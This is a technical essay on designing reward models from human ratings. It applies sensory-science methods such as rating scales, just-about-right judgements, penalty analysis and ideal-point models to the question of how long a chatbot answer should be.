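All this assumes that a 7 for a kettle answer means roughly the same as a 7 for a tax answer. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe two theories of how people produce scores. In the absolute theory, people compare each product with remembered examples of a 1, a 2 and so on. In the relative theory, they rank the products in front of them and use the numbers to show how far apart the products are. Wichchukit and O'Mahony conclude that the relative theory fits purely numerical scales better, while people use scales made of phrases in a more absolute way.

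Lim is more sceptical. She expects untrained people to rate samples relative to one another on any category scale, and thinks their ratings can be used to compare samples but not to state how much anyone liked them. If this applies to chatbot answers, an unlabelled slider may show little more than the order of the answers and the sizes of the gaps between them. Labelling the levels with phrases would be an easy precaution, though Wichchukit and O'Mahony warn that a phrase can mean different things to different people, or to the same person later.

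### Ceilings, spacing and drift

People avoid the ends of a rating scale, partly because something better or worse may come later. Lim writes that this can reduce a nine-point scale to seven points and make it hard to separate samples that people like very much. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn little about the difference between a good answer and an outstanding one, so it would give the policy little extra reward for outstanding answers.

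The steps between the phrases are also unequal. Jara Solís, Araya Quesada and colleagues (2022), in *Is the R-index method for eliciting preference measures*, object that researchers who average the nine categories "erroneously" treat them as equally spaced. The objection matters most when people disagree. In the kettle table, the 100-word answer leads by the step from 6 to 9 among the sixty quick readers, and the 180-word answer leads by the step from 4 to 7 among the other forty. The means treat these two steps as equal. If the step from 4 to 7 were more than one and a half times as large as the step from 6 to 9, the 180-word answer would lead on average. The share of people giving at least 6 doesn't depend on equal spacing.

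Ratings also depend on the other samples in a session. Lim describes an experiment in which people rated diluted fruit juices alongside full-strength ones. Participants liked the diluted juices less when the experimenters called all the samples fruit juice than when the diluted ones were called "commercial drinks". In another experiment, which used soft drinks with different amounts of sugar, the best-liked concentration was lower when the less sugary drinks appeared more often. The candidate set can therefore move an interior optimum even if nobody's underlying taste changes. The best-liked answer length may similarly be shorter if raters see mostly short answers, but these experiments didn't test that.

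Memory is another source of error. Wichchukit and O'Mahony report that tasters can forget a sensation and the score they gave it within seconds. They recommend letting people taste again and change earlier scores, which reduces such mistakes. Raters of chatbot answers can likewise reread answers and change their scores if the answers stay on the screen. Presenting answers in random order also helps, but only on average across many raters, so it can't correct the score of an answer that was rated only once.

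### Correcting for personal use of the scale

Some people tend to give higher scores than others. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019), 40 crowdworkers rated the readability of chatbot responses on a six-point scale. Reliability was 0.75 when the calculation ignored this difference between raters and 0.59 when it counted the difference as disagreement. When another 40 crowdworkers scored responses relative to a reference response with a stated value, both figures were 0.83. The reference probably helped, but Santhanam and Shaikh also normalised these scores before the comparison, which may explain part of the improvement.

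A common correction is centring, which means subtracting each rater's mean from all of that rater's scores. Wichchukit and O'Mahony give an example of three people who feel the same about four products but use different numbers:

| Person | Scores for the four products | Mean | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 8, 5, 1 | 5.75 | 3.25, 2.25, −0.75, −4.75 |
| 2 | 7, 6, 4, 1 | 4.50 | 2.50, 1.50, −0.50, −3.50 |
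| 3 | 8, 7, 5, 2 | 5.50 | 2.50, 1.50, −0.50, −3.50 |

Centring makes the second and third people's scores identical. Dividing each person's centred scores by their standard deviation would make the first person's scores match too, with all three giving the best product a little over 1 and the worst about −1.5.

The correction discards much of the information that makes ratings useful. Suppose one rater sees four good answers and gives them 7, 8, 8 and 9, while another sees four bad ones and gives them 2, 3, 3 and 4. Subtracting each rater's mean turns both sets into −1, 0, 0 and 1, so the best bad answer ties with the best good one. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes a nearly indifferent rater count as much as one with strong feelings, which is also a weakness of pairwise votes.

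A gentler method estimates each rater's habit together with the reward:

loss = Σ (r(x, y) + bᵢ − s)²

Here bᵢ is how far rater i tends to score above or below other people. If raters judge some of the same answers, the model can estimate bᵢ from those answers without removing real differences in quality. If they judge neither the same answers nor similar ones, the model can't separate a rater's harshness from the low quality of the answers that rater saw.

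In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model for each rater, which avoided mixing people's scales. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, five for each of 400 requests, from −2 to 2. Three language models each gave the same ideas seven scores from 0 to 100, which Gu and colleagues added together.

Most of the training loss concerns the ranking of the five ideas for a request. Gu and colleagues turn each rating s into a target probability proportional to exp(s/0.5), and train the model's scores to reproduce these probabilities. Adding a constant to all five scores doesn't affect this part of the loss, so a second part, with a weight of 0.1, fixes their level. It uses a Huber loss, which equals half the squared error for small errors but grows linearly for large ones, so an occasional unusual rating has less influence.

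They then tested each reward model on requests it had not trained on:

| Source of training ratings | Pairs ordered as PhD 1 rated them | Pairs ordered as PhD 2 rated them |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

A person's own ratings worked best, but the other researcher's ratings came within two points for PhD 1 and a little over five for PhD 2. The language models' ratings did much worse, though part of that gap may be because only the reward models trained on them also received a literature review. Gu and colleagues then trained a policy for each researcher. The two researchers preferred their own policy's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, but chance could easily produce those margins. Even if the benefit is real, few chatbot users would supply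 2,000 ratings to get it.

### Ordinal reward models

An ordinal model respects the order of the categories without assuming equal steps between them. In a standard version,

P(rating is k or higher) = σ(r(x, y) − cₖ)

where cₖ is the boundary a response must cross to earn at least k. The model estimates the boundaries from the data, so the step from 8 to 9 can be larger than the step from 5 to 6. It can also give each rater separate boundaries, which allows for people who avoid the ends of the scale.

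This corrects the spacing but can't represent every kind of disagreement. With shared boundaries, a response with a higher score must have a larger share of ratings above every threshold. The kettle ratings don't fit this pattern, because the 180-word answer has the larger share at a threshold of 6 and the 100-word answer has the larger share at 7.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a separate probability for each rating from 1 to 9. It obtains these from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits. The reward is the mean of that distribution:

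r(x, y) = Σ s × p(s)

If the model gave the 100-word kettle answer a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of a 4, the answer's reward would be its expected score, 7.0. The same prediction gives the answer a 60% chance of scoring at least 6, so a developer could use the model to find either optimum.

The training data, however, were about 130,000 preference pairs without individual liking scores. For each pair, training increases the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. This pushes the chosen response towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, whether or not people would give those ratings. The researchers therefore labelled responses "good", "normal" or "bad", and trained the model to rate good ones 7–9, normal ones 4–6 and bad ones 1–3.

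The labels mostly improved the level of the scores. Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the labels generally scored the good ones in the top region and the bad ones in the bottom region. The labels also cut the model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%. But across four benchmarks and four model sizes, they changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point, sometimes for the worse. An AI system supplied most of the labels for general prompts, and people made simple corrections, so these results don't show how well the method would work with ordinary people's ratings.

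### What earned the rating?

Suppose raters give a short, accurate kettle answer 8 and a long, inaccurate one 5. If every short answer in the data is accurate and every long one is inaccurate, a reward model can attribute the three-point gap to length, to accuracy or to any mixture of the two. These explanations fit the ratings equally well but predict different scores for a long, accurate answer, which should score 5 if length caused the whole gap and 8 if accuracy did. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them, but examples in which length and accuracy vary separately would.

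In the olive-oil study, consumers tended to give lower liking scores to the oils that 18 experts rated higher for quality, but the scores can't show why. Guinard and colleagues suggest that consumers may dislike bitter and pungent oils, or may have grown used to slightly rancid ones. A producer might respond differently to each explanation.

Gu and colleagues tried to keep their reward model from rewarding style. Before it scored an idea, another language model rewrote the idea in plain language without changing its scientific content. They also subtracted a length penalty from the score, which rose from 0 at 2,000 characters to 2 at 4,000. GPT-5.6 Terra, judging policies trained on its own ratings, preferred the version with rewriting in 45 of 76 comparisons, which is weak evidence that rewriting helped. Both versions used the length penalty, so the experiment doesn't show what effect the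 penalty had.

Rewriting answers in a neutral style makes sense when wording distracts from the content. But in an answer about a kettle, warmth and length may be part of what people like, and a neutral rewrite would remove the differences the developer wants to study. The developer could instead collect ratings for several versions of one answer that give the same instructions at different lengths. Any consistent difference in liking would then come from length, though every other attribute would need its own set of versions.

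## What do "too much" and "too little" judgements tell a reward model?

To learn whether length affects liking, a developer can also ask raters about length directly. On a just-about-right scale, a rater judges one attribute as too little, about right or too much. Some versions split "too little" and "too much" into "slightly" and "much", which makes five points. If we code the three basic answers as −1, 0 and 1, the best score is 0, whereas the best score on a liking scale is the highest one.

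A "too much" or "too little" judgement can point to a better answer than any the rater saw. Suppose the only candidates are the 180-word and 400-word kettle answers, and a rater prefers the shorter one. A Bradley–Terry fit makes 180 words the best length. If the rater also marks both answers as too long, the best length for that rater must be under 180 words. If the rater then marks a 100-word answer as too short, the best length is between 100 and 180 words, even though nobody has written an answer of that length.

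### The amount, and whether it is right

Unlike a just-about-right judgement, an intensity rating doesn't show whether the amount is good. A well-known example is the verbosity scale in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA with 10,681 prompts and two responses to each. About 1,000 American raters scored the responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with at least three raters per response. A 4 for helpfulness is always good, but the verbosity scale runs from succinct to verbose, so a 4 on it doesn't show whether the response is too verbose.

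Suppose a developer adds verbosity to the reward with a single weight w:

r = other qualities + w × verbosity

Like the linear reward based on word count, this can only put the optimum at one end of the scale. A penalty on the distance from 2 puts it in the middle:

r = other qualities − w × |verbosity − 2|

With w = 0.5, verbosity changes the reward as follows:

| Verbosity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
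|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weight | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Distance penalty | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The developer still needs a source for the 2. On a just-about-right scale, raters supply it by comparing the response with what they wanted. The penalty is then −w × |j|, where j is the rating (−1, 0 or 1).

A straight-line analysis can also make an attribute look unimportant. In HelpSteer2, verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, down from 0.26 in the original HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the newer raters less. But if there were equal numbers of responses at each verbosity level, with mean helpfulness of 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2, the correlation would be zero, even though the wrong verbosity could lower mean helpfulness by two points. Responses also grew from about 500 characters in HelpSteer to 1,500 in HelpSteer2.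 If most of the older responses were on the rising side of a peak and the newer ones were on both sides, the correlation would fall. We could tell which explanation is right from the mean helpfulness at each verbosity level, but not from the correlation alone.

When Wang and colleagues combined the ratings into one reward, they gave weight to helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but none to verbosity or complexity. They still needed a verbosity target for SteerLM, a method that trains a language model to write responses with requested attribute scores. Requesting a 2 for both verbosity and complexity produced better responses than requesting a 4 for both, the setting for the original dataset. They found this target, which lies between the ends of the scale, by trial and used it for every prompt. Because they changed both attributes together, the result doesn't show how much verbosity contributed.

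NVIDIA later went back to collecting judgements of the whole response. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked raters to say which of two responses was better and by how much, and to explain why in a sentence or two. Raters could complain about length only in that written explanation.

### What does the wrong amount cost?

A just-about-right rating gives the direction of a problem but not its importance. Food researchers therefore often ask for overall liking as well and combine the two in a penalty analysis. Suppose 100 people rate the 400-word kettle answer in both ways:

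| Judgement of length | Raters | Mean liking | Drop from "about right" | Drop × share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About right | 50 | 7.2 | – | – |
| Too long | 40 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Too short | 10 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.12 |

People who found the answer too short disliked it almost as much as those who found it too long, but there were far fewer of them. Weighted by group size, the drops in rating add up to 0.72, the difference between the satisfied group's mean of 7.2 and the overall mean of 6.48.

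A shorter answer is unlikely to gain the full 0.60, because cutting the text would also make it too short for some people who were happy with it. If the cut left 55 people saying about right, 15 too long and 30 too short, with the same mean liking in each group, the overall mean would rise only to about 6.6. The estimate for the smallest group is also imprecise because it has only ten people. If liking scores within each group had a standard deviation of 1.8, the standard error would be about 0.6 for the 1.2-point drop and 0.4 for the 1.5-point drop. Asking about length can also change reported liking, so the scores may differ from those people would have given without the second question.

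### Two meanings of "about right"

If a developer collects judgements at several lengths, the scale can define two different optima. Here are invented results for 100 people, most of whom want something quick:

| Words | Too short | About right | Too long | Too long minus too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42 | 56 | 2 | −40 |
| 140 | 34 | 48 | 18 | −16 |
| 180 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 260 | 8 | 36 | 56 | +48 |
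| 400 | 0 | 10 | 90 | +90 |

More people call the 100-word answer about right than any other. But the complaints balance at 180 words, where only 40 people are satisfied.

Which answer length scores best can depend on whether the reward model removes the signs from the ratings before or after averaging them. If it removes them before, it penalises the share of people who complain, and the optimum is 100 words. If it averages the signed ratings first and then measures the distance from zero, the 180-word answer gets a perfect score, because thirty ratings of −1 cancel thirty ratings of 1.

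Suppose each person finds a range of lengths about right. Adding a word to the answer moves it one word further from the range of everyone who finds it too long and one word closer to the range of everyone who finds it too short, so the total distance is smallest at the balance point, where the two groups are equal in size. A developer who wants to satisfy as many people as possible would choose 100 words, while one who wants to minimize the average distance would choose 180.

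Neither optimum reflects how much harm an answer does by being too long or too short. With the drops from the penalty analysis, the expected loss of liking is 1.5 × the share who say too long plus 1.2 × the share who say too short, which is lowest at 100 words. If an answer that is too short lowered liking by 3 points instead of 1.2, perhaps because people damaged their kettles, the best of these five lengths would be 260 words.

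### Distance from the ideal in AI answers

The best direct evidence on language models comes from a study that fitted a distance penalty to human ratings. Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, took 300 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each question had four answers, which made 1,200 in all. Two came from forum users, one top-voted and one picked at random from the rest. ChatGPT wrote the other two in May 2023, one from a plain prompt and one from a prompt that asked for a more casual style. Three crowdworkers rated each answer:

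| Rating | Scale | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0 (not accurate) to 3 (accurate) | 3 |
| Amount of information | −1 (not enough), 0 (sufficient), 1 (too much) | 0 |
| Formality | −1 (too casual), 0, 1 (too formal) | 0 |
| Acceptability | 0 (unacceptable) to 3 (acceptable) | 3 |

The researchers then predicted acceptability from the distance between each of the other ratings and its ideal. Their fitted model is

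acceptability = 3 − 2.048 × (3 − factuality)/3 − 0.739 × |information| − 0.335 × |formality|

They fitted it to 80% of the data, and on the remaining 20% its predictions had a correlation of 0.853 with the actual ratings.

The equation printed in the paper swaps the labels for factuality and formality. It subtracts 3 from formality, which never exceeds 1, and would penalise answers for being accurate. One example confirms the error. A forum user's answer about why people hate their recorded voices had average ratings of 1.7 for factuality, −1.0 for information and −0.7 for formality. The corrected formula predicts an acceptability of 1.1, close to the actual 1.0, while the printed version predicts −1.6, which is outside the scale.

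Kamoda and colleagues conclude that factuality matters most, with roughly three times the weight of information. That ratio depends on the scales, because the factuality weight covers three steps, from completely accurate to completely inaccurate, while the information scale has only one step on each side. A single step down in factuality lowers the score by 0.68 points, slightly less than the 0.74 for giving too much or too little information. So inaccuracy can do the most harm, but giving the wrong amount of information is about as harmful as a small lapse in accuracy.

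The high correlation may also be inflated. The fit appears to use individual ratings, so the same rater who judged an answer's information and formality also gave the acceptability score being predicted. A rater who disliked an answer might have marked it down on everything. When GPT-4 supplied the three attribute ratings instead, the weighted score's correlation with human acceptability was 0.72, against 0.70 when GPT-4 rated acceptability directly. With a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, the weighted score gave a similarly small gain, from 0.72 to 0.74. Giving all three attributes equal weight changed the correlations by only about 0.01.

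The raters also didn't agree closely. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. It was 0.50 for information, 0.37 for formality and 0.31 for factuality. The researchers also report a combined figure of 0.74, but this pools ratings from different scales, so raters can seem to agree simply because good factuality scores are near 3 and good formality scores are near 0. All three raters gave the same judgement of information for 53% of answers, which leaves a reward model with no unanimous judgement to learn from for the other 47%.

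The study provides little evidence about the best length, because the answers hardly varied in length. ChatGPT had instructions to write 75–100 words, and the human answers averaged a similar length.

### What disappears with the direction

An absolute value gives "too little" and "too much" the same cost. Kamoda and colleagues also fitted a decision tree, which sorts answers with a series of yes-or-no questions and can treat the two sides differently. Among answers that raters called fully accurate, it found these groups:

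| Information | Formality | Share with the top acceptability score |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough | Any | 5% |
| Sufficient or too much | Too casual | 8% |
| Sufficient or too much | About right or too formal | About 77% |

The tree separated "not enough" from the other two judgements but never separated "sufficient" from "too much". Excess may have done little harm, or complaints about it may have been too rare to matter, since the human answers tended to lack information and be casual.

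Formality also had a larger effect than its weight of 0.335 suggests. Among accurate answers with enough information, mean acceptability was about 2.0 for those marked too casual and 2.8 for the rest. The linear model may have averaged a serious problem, being too casual, with a minor one, being too formal. Casual language may also stand out more when nothing else is wrong. The tree predicted slightly worse overall, with a correlation of 0.830, so these differences don't show that a signed model would have done better on this dataset. But they suggest that developers should give "too much" and "too little" separate weights and check whether the weights differ.

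Direction matters even more when different users need opposite changes. Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWSIM*, built a simulator of people who learn from a chatbot. It divides a topic into ideas, records which ideas depend on others, and tracks what the simulated user understands after each reply. One of its measures, delivery calibration, is

2PR / (P + R)

The user makes progress on a share P of the ideas the chatbot explains, and on a share R of the ideas the user is ready to learn. A chatbot that explains a lot might have P = 0.3 and R = 0.9, and one that explains very little might have P = 0.9 and R = 0.3. Both score 0.45, although the first should explain less and the second should explain more.

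In simulations with nine language models, 65% of the ideas explained to novices were wasted because the user lacked the background or was overloaded. For advanced users, the main problem was repeating what they already knew, which accounted for 89%. A developer who saw a low calibration score might simplify the answers, which would help novices but make things worse for advanced users.

These percentages come from simulated people, but Lee and colleagues also had real participants talk with chatbots and then rate calibration on a single ten-point scale. Agreement between the simulator and the participants on which chatbot did better was lower for calibration than for any other measure, at 67% for mathematics and 64% for expert questions. The researchers suggest that one subjective rating may not capture calibration well. Asking participants whether the explanation was too basic, about right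 or too advanced would be a simple way to test this.

### When opposite complaints cancel out

Parents who ask a chatbot about a sick child also complain of both "too much" and "too little". In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (2026), Huang, Cecil and colleagues surveyed 191 American caregivers about GPT-4o's answers to questions on childhood infections. The model answered each question in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Participants rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5, overall and on eight dimensions. Comprehensiveness (the breadth of an answer) was the only dimension without a significant effect on the overall rating. One extra point on it multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.33), compared with 2.53 for usefulness.

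It would be easy to conclude that caregivers didn't mind how much an answer covered. Their 415 negative comments give a different impression:

| Attribute | Comments that there was too little | Comments that there was too much |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 116 | 120 |
| Warmth | 77 | 37 |

If we code these complaints as −1 and 1, the 236 about length and detail add up to only 4. The average is therefore close to zero, and a developer who looked only at that would see almost nothing to fix.

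The comments don't prove that a hidden peak caused the weak result for comprehensiveness. Participants rated how satisfied they were with each dimension, not how much of it an answer had, so overall satisfaction could rise steadily with those ratings even if the best length were somewhere in the middle. Huang and colleagues suggest instead that thoroughness, a neighbouring dimension about depth, absorbed part of the effect. The complaints also concerned different answers, so people who found a brief answer too short and people who found a detailed one too long may both have been right.

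In their comments, caregivers who complained about a lack of detail often wanted to know when to see a doctor, where the information came from or why the chatbot recommended something, rather than to read a longer answer. One participant compared a short, unsupported reply to "the Temu answer to an Amazon question". A reward model trained on "not enough detail" labels might learn to favour longer answers, even when one sentence about warning signs would have helped more. Developers would learn more by asking separate questions about next steps, sources and reasons.

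The right amount of warmth depends on the person and the situation. Eighteen participants rejected any display of empathy from an AI system. Others welcomed reassurance in some situations but wanted a plain, professional tone when the question was urgent. A reward model can adjust its optimum to the urgency of a question because its input includes the prompt, but it can't adjust to the person asking unless the developer provides information about them.

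### Why might a rater say "too long"?

Someone who marks an answer as too long is comparing the length they perceive with the length they want. Suppose one rater sees the answer as 8 on a ten-point length scale and wants a 6, while another sees it as 5 and wants a 3. Both mark it as too long. Clearer headings might satisfy the first rater by making the answer feel shorter, but the second wants less text. In the sugar experiment described earlier, people who differed in liking gave similar intensity ratings, so they differed in what they wanted. We can't tell from a just-about-right label alone whether raters also differ this way about answer length.

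Separate intensity ratings don't remove subjectivity. In HelpSteer2, raters initially agreed less about verbosity (0.34) than about helpfulness (0.47), on a measure that corrects for chance. After clearer guidance and quality checks, agreement rose to 0.54 for verbosity and 0.71 for helpfulness. Verbosity ratings varied less from response to response, which tends to lower such measures, but raters clearly didn't all judge length the same way.

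A rater may also say "too long" because something else is wrong. If a cold, repetitive answer annoys people, they may complain about both its tone and its length. Suppose the forty people in the penalty analysis who found the kettle answer too long also found it too cold, and nobody else did. Analysing each attribute separately would give a weighted drop of 0.60 for length and another 0.52 for warmth, although both drops come from the same forty people's low scores. The warmth figure is smaller because the group satisfied with the answer's warmth includes the ten people who found it too short, and they lower that group's mean liking to 7.0. Analysing the attributes together helps only if some people make one complaint without the other.

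The same problem affects Kamoda and colleagues' estimated weights. The human-written answers were on average less accurate, less informative and more casual than ChatGPT's, so part of the apparent effect of one attribute could be due to another. Huang and colleagues tried to reduce such overlap by first testing their dimensions on 40 caregivers and merging the dimensions that were hard to tell apart. Comprehensiveness and thoroughness were still close enough for one to obscure the other.

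Some people may also give the judgement that seems respectable. A rater who skimmed a long medical explanation might call its length about right to avoid seeming careless, or might say that a chatbot was too warm because wanting comfort from a machine feels embarrassing. The caregiver study is weak evidence of this. Before seeing any answers, participants ranked accuracy and credibility as most important and warmth as least important. Yet when they rated answers, the odds ratio for warmth was 1.48, almost the same as the 1.52 for credibility. This isn't proof of dishonest reporting, because people may not know what will affect them, and credibility may vary too little between answers to show its full effect. A developer could check whether people who mark long answers as about right then ask the chatbot for a shorter version.

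## What optimum do ideal-point ratings define?

An ideal point is the level of each attribute that a person would like best, so the optimum for that person is the response closest to it. It gives more information than a rater's label that a 400-word answer is too long, which doesn't show how much shorter the answer should be. A developer can ask people to state their ideals or infer them from choices between responses.

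### People and answers on one line

Coombs set out the idea in 1950, in a paper with the title *Psychological Scaling without a Unit of Measurement*. If we place the three kettle answers on a line at 100, 180 and 400 words and assume, as he did, that each person prefers the nearest one, the points halfway between them (140, 250 and 290) divide the line into four regions:

| Ideal length | Order from best to worst |
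|---|---|
| Under 140 words | 100, 180, 400 |
| 140 to 250 words | 180, 100, 400 |
| 250 to 290 words | 180, 400, 100 |
| Over 290 words | 400, 180, 100 |

The forty readers in the divided kettle group, who wanted about 260 words, belong in the third row. If we fold the line at 260 so that both halves point the same way, the answers lie along it in the order these readers prefer them. Coombs started from people's rankings and "unfolded" them to recover the line.

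The method can also show that a single line based on length is the wrong model. Three answers can be ranked in six orders, but the model rules out the two that put the 180-word answer last. If many raters gave those rankings, length alone couldn't explain their choices.

Rankings also contain some information about the distances between answers. Suppose we add a 600-word answer, and someone with an ideal of 320 words ranks the four answers in the order 400, 180, 100, 600. Under the model, this order is possible only if the gap between the two longest answers is wider than the gap between the two shortest. We can infer this without counting words, which is useful for an attribute such as warmth that has no natural unit.

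### Inferring an ideal from choices

To turn the idea into a reward, we can use minus the squared distance from the person's ideal:

rᵢ(y) = −(length of y − aᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is person i's ideal length. The reward is zero at the ideal and falls on both sides of it. For answers of 200 and 600 words, the difference in reward is

r(200) − r(600) = (600 − a)² − (200 − a)² = 800 × (400 − a)

This is positive when a is below 400, so anyone whose ideal is below 400 words picks the shorter answer. One choice shows only which side of 400 the ideal is on, but further choices can narrow it down. Suppose a rater's ideal is 260 words, and all we know at first is that it lies between 0 and 800:

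| Answers offered | Halfway point | Rater picks | Ideal must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 or 600 words | 400 | 200 | 0 and 400 |
| 100 or 300 words | 200 | 300 | 200 and 400 |
| 200 or 400 words | 300 | 200 | 200 and 300 |
| 150 or 350 words | 250 | 350 | 250 and 300 |
| 250 or 300 words | 275 | 250 | 250 and 275 |

Five choices have located the ideal to within 25 words, although nobody asked the rater to state it.

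Real raters are less consistent, especially when two answers are about equally far from their ideal. If we put the distance into the Bradley–Terry model, that inconsistency helps us estimate the ideal. Suppose we measure length in hundreds of words and score each answer as −0.25 times its squared distance from the ideal length, a. The chance of picking 200 words over 600 is then σ(2 × (4 − a)), which is 88% for an ideal of 300 words, 73% for 350 and 50% for 400. The 0.25 is the rater's sensitivity to length, which a developer would have to estimate from choices between several pairs.

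A developer can fit this model with ordinary pairwise data. The expression −(x − a)² expands to −x² + 2ax − a², and the last term is the same for every answer, so it cancels in any comparison. That leaves a reward of bx − cx², with word count and its square as features. If the fitted c is positive, the ideal is b/(2c). If c is zero or negative, the choices provide no evidence of an interior optimum.

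When responses differ on several attributes, each choice between two of them shows which side of a boundary the person's ideal is on. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) reports that ranking m items usually takes on the order of m log m comparisons, but only d log m if people choose by distance in d dimensions. For 1,000 responses and five attributes, that is roughly 50 comparisons instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The lower figure applies only if those five attributes cover what people care about.

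### Asking people to state their ideal

Inferring people's ideals from their choices assumes that they choose the answer closest to their ideal. Asking them directly avoids this assumption, but the developer must then trust them to know what they want, and what they say they want may not match what they like in practice.

Consumer researchers using the Ideal Profile Method ask people directly about their ideal product. Worch explains in *The Ideal Profile Analysis* that consumers try a product, rate the intensity of each attribute, and rate its ideal intensity on the same scale. They also say how much they like the product. Marques and colleagues group the method with just-about-right scales as tools for optimising products. A just-about-right scale records the direction of the gap between the product and the ideal and, if it has five or more points, roughly its size. The Ideal Profile Method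 also records where each lies on the intensity scale.

Consumers answer the ideal question again for every product. Here is how one rater might judge the kettle answers, with length on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Answer | Perceived length | Ideal length | Liking, 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 20 | 44 | 5 |
| 180 words | 40 | 42 | 8 |
| 400 words | 85 | 40 | 4 |

The three ideals are close together, so the rater seems to have a single ideal of about 42. A developer could then train one model to predict perceived length and reward answers whose predicted value is close to 42.

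Thierry Worch, Sébastien Lê and their colleagues published the main papers on the method in the journal *Food Quality and Preference*, including *Ideal Profile Method (IPM)* (2013). In *Assessment of the consistency of ideal profiles according to non-ideal data* (2012), they propose two checks on stated ideals. The first is whether the ideal agrees with the person's other answers. For example, someone who likes sweeter products more should also describe a fairly sweet ideal. The kettle rater passes because the best-liked answer has a perceived length of 40, close to the stated ideal of 42. The second check is whether the person would like the ideal product more than the products tested. A quadratic curve through the three liking scores predicts a score of about 8.1 at a length of 42, slightly above the best actual score, so the rater passes this check too.

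When Worch and colleagues applied these checks to perfumes, the panel as a whole was consistent, but individuals varied more. Stated ideals may therefore be safer to rely on when training one reward model for everybody than when training a separate model for each user. Lê and Worch call data on stated ideals "questionable" because consumers are rating products that don't exist, and recommend checking consistency before any analysis. The checks are also limited because they use scores for other products to predict how much someone would like the ideal.

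A better test is to make the ideal product and let people try it. Worch describes a study that came close to this. Researchers made 18 skin creams with different amounts of oil and emulsifier, and 72 women rated eight of them on 13 attributes. The women's ideals were consistent and similar, and two untested creams, numbers 2 and 9, had the characteristics of the ideal. In a second session, 65 of the women rated those two with six of the earlier creams. The table shows liking relative to the average of all eight:

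| Cream | Appearance | Texture during application | Texture afterwards | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (matched the ideal) | −0.01 | −0.19 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 9 (matched the ideal) | 0.62 | 0.42 | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| 17 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Cream 2 came first overall and cream 9 third. But the women liked cream 2 only slightly more than cream 8, which they had already tried, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their ideals pointed to good creams, but not to one that was clearly better than the best existing cream.

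### How PAL learns many ideals at once

PAL (pluralistic alignment) applies Coombs's idea to reward models. It infers ideals from pairwise choices and requires a record of which rater made each choice, but nobody has to name or rate an attribute.

The main obstacle is that the model needs a suitable measure of distance. Even for length, the choice of scale matters. On a scale of word counts, the boundary between 200 and 600 words is at 400. If people instead perceive length in ratios, so that doubling an answer always feels like the same step, the boundary is at √(200 × 600), or about 346. A rater with an ideal of 370 words would pick the short answer on the first scale and the long one on the second. PAL learns its scale from the choices, in five steps:

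1. An existing foundation model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers.
2. PAL adds a few prototype ideals, p₁ to p_K, which all users share and which have the same form as those lists.
3. Each user has K weights, none of them negative, that add up to one. The user's ideal is the weighted average of the prototypes, aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + … + wᵢ_K p_K.
4. A small neural network, f, moves the responses and the ideal into a new space.
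5. PAL predicts that the user will choose whichever response is nearer to the ideal in that space.

The reward is therefore

rᵢ(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(aᵢ)‖²

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of squared differences across all dimensions. Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign and treat lower values as better. Training starts from random prototypes and weights. After each batch of choices, the algorithm adjusts the network, the prototypes and the weights together to improve its predictions. When a new user arrives, it keeps the network and prototypes fixed and learns only that user's weights, which takes far fewer choices than training a new model.

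If length were the only attribute and f changed nothing, a user with weights of 0.6 on a 100-word prototype and 0.4 on a 500-word prototype would have an ideal of 260 words. In practice the dimensions have no names, so a developer can tell which responses are closest to a user's ideal but can't read a preferred length directly from it.

Chen and colleagues got their best results when they built the differences in taste into the data themselves. In one experiment, each artificial user had a single interest, such as art or mathematics, and agreed with statements that matched it. With enough choices per user and as many prototypes as interests, accuracy approached 100%. In another, they added colour filters to pictures to create two groups with opposite tastes. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices at one mixture of filtered and original pictures, compared with 75.4% for a model with one shared taste.

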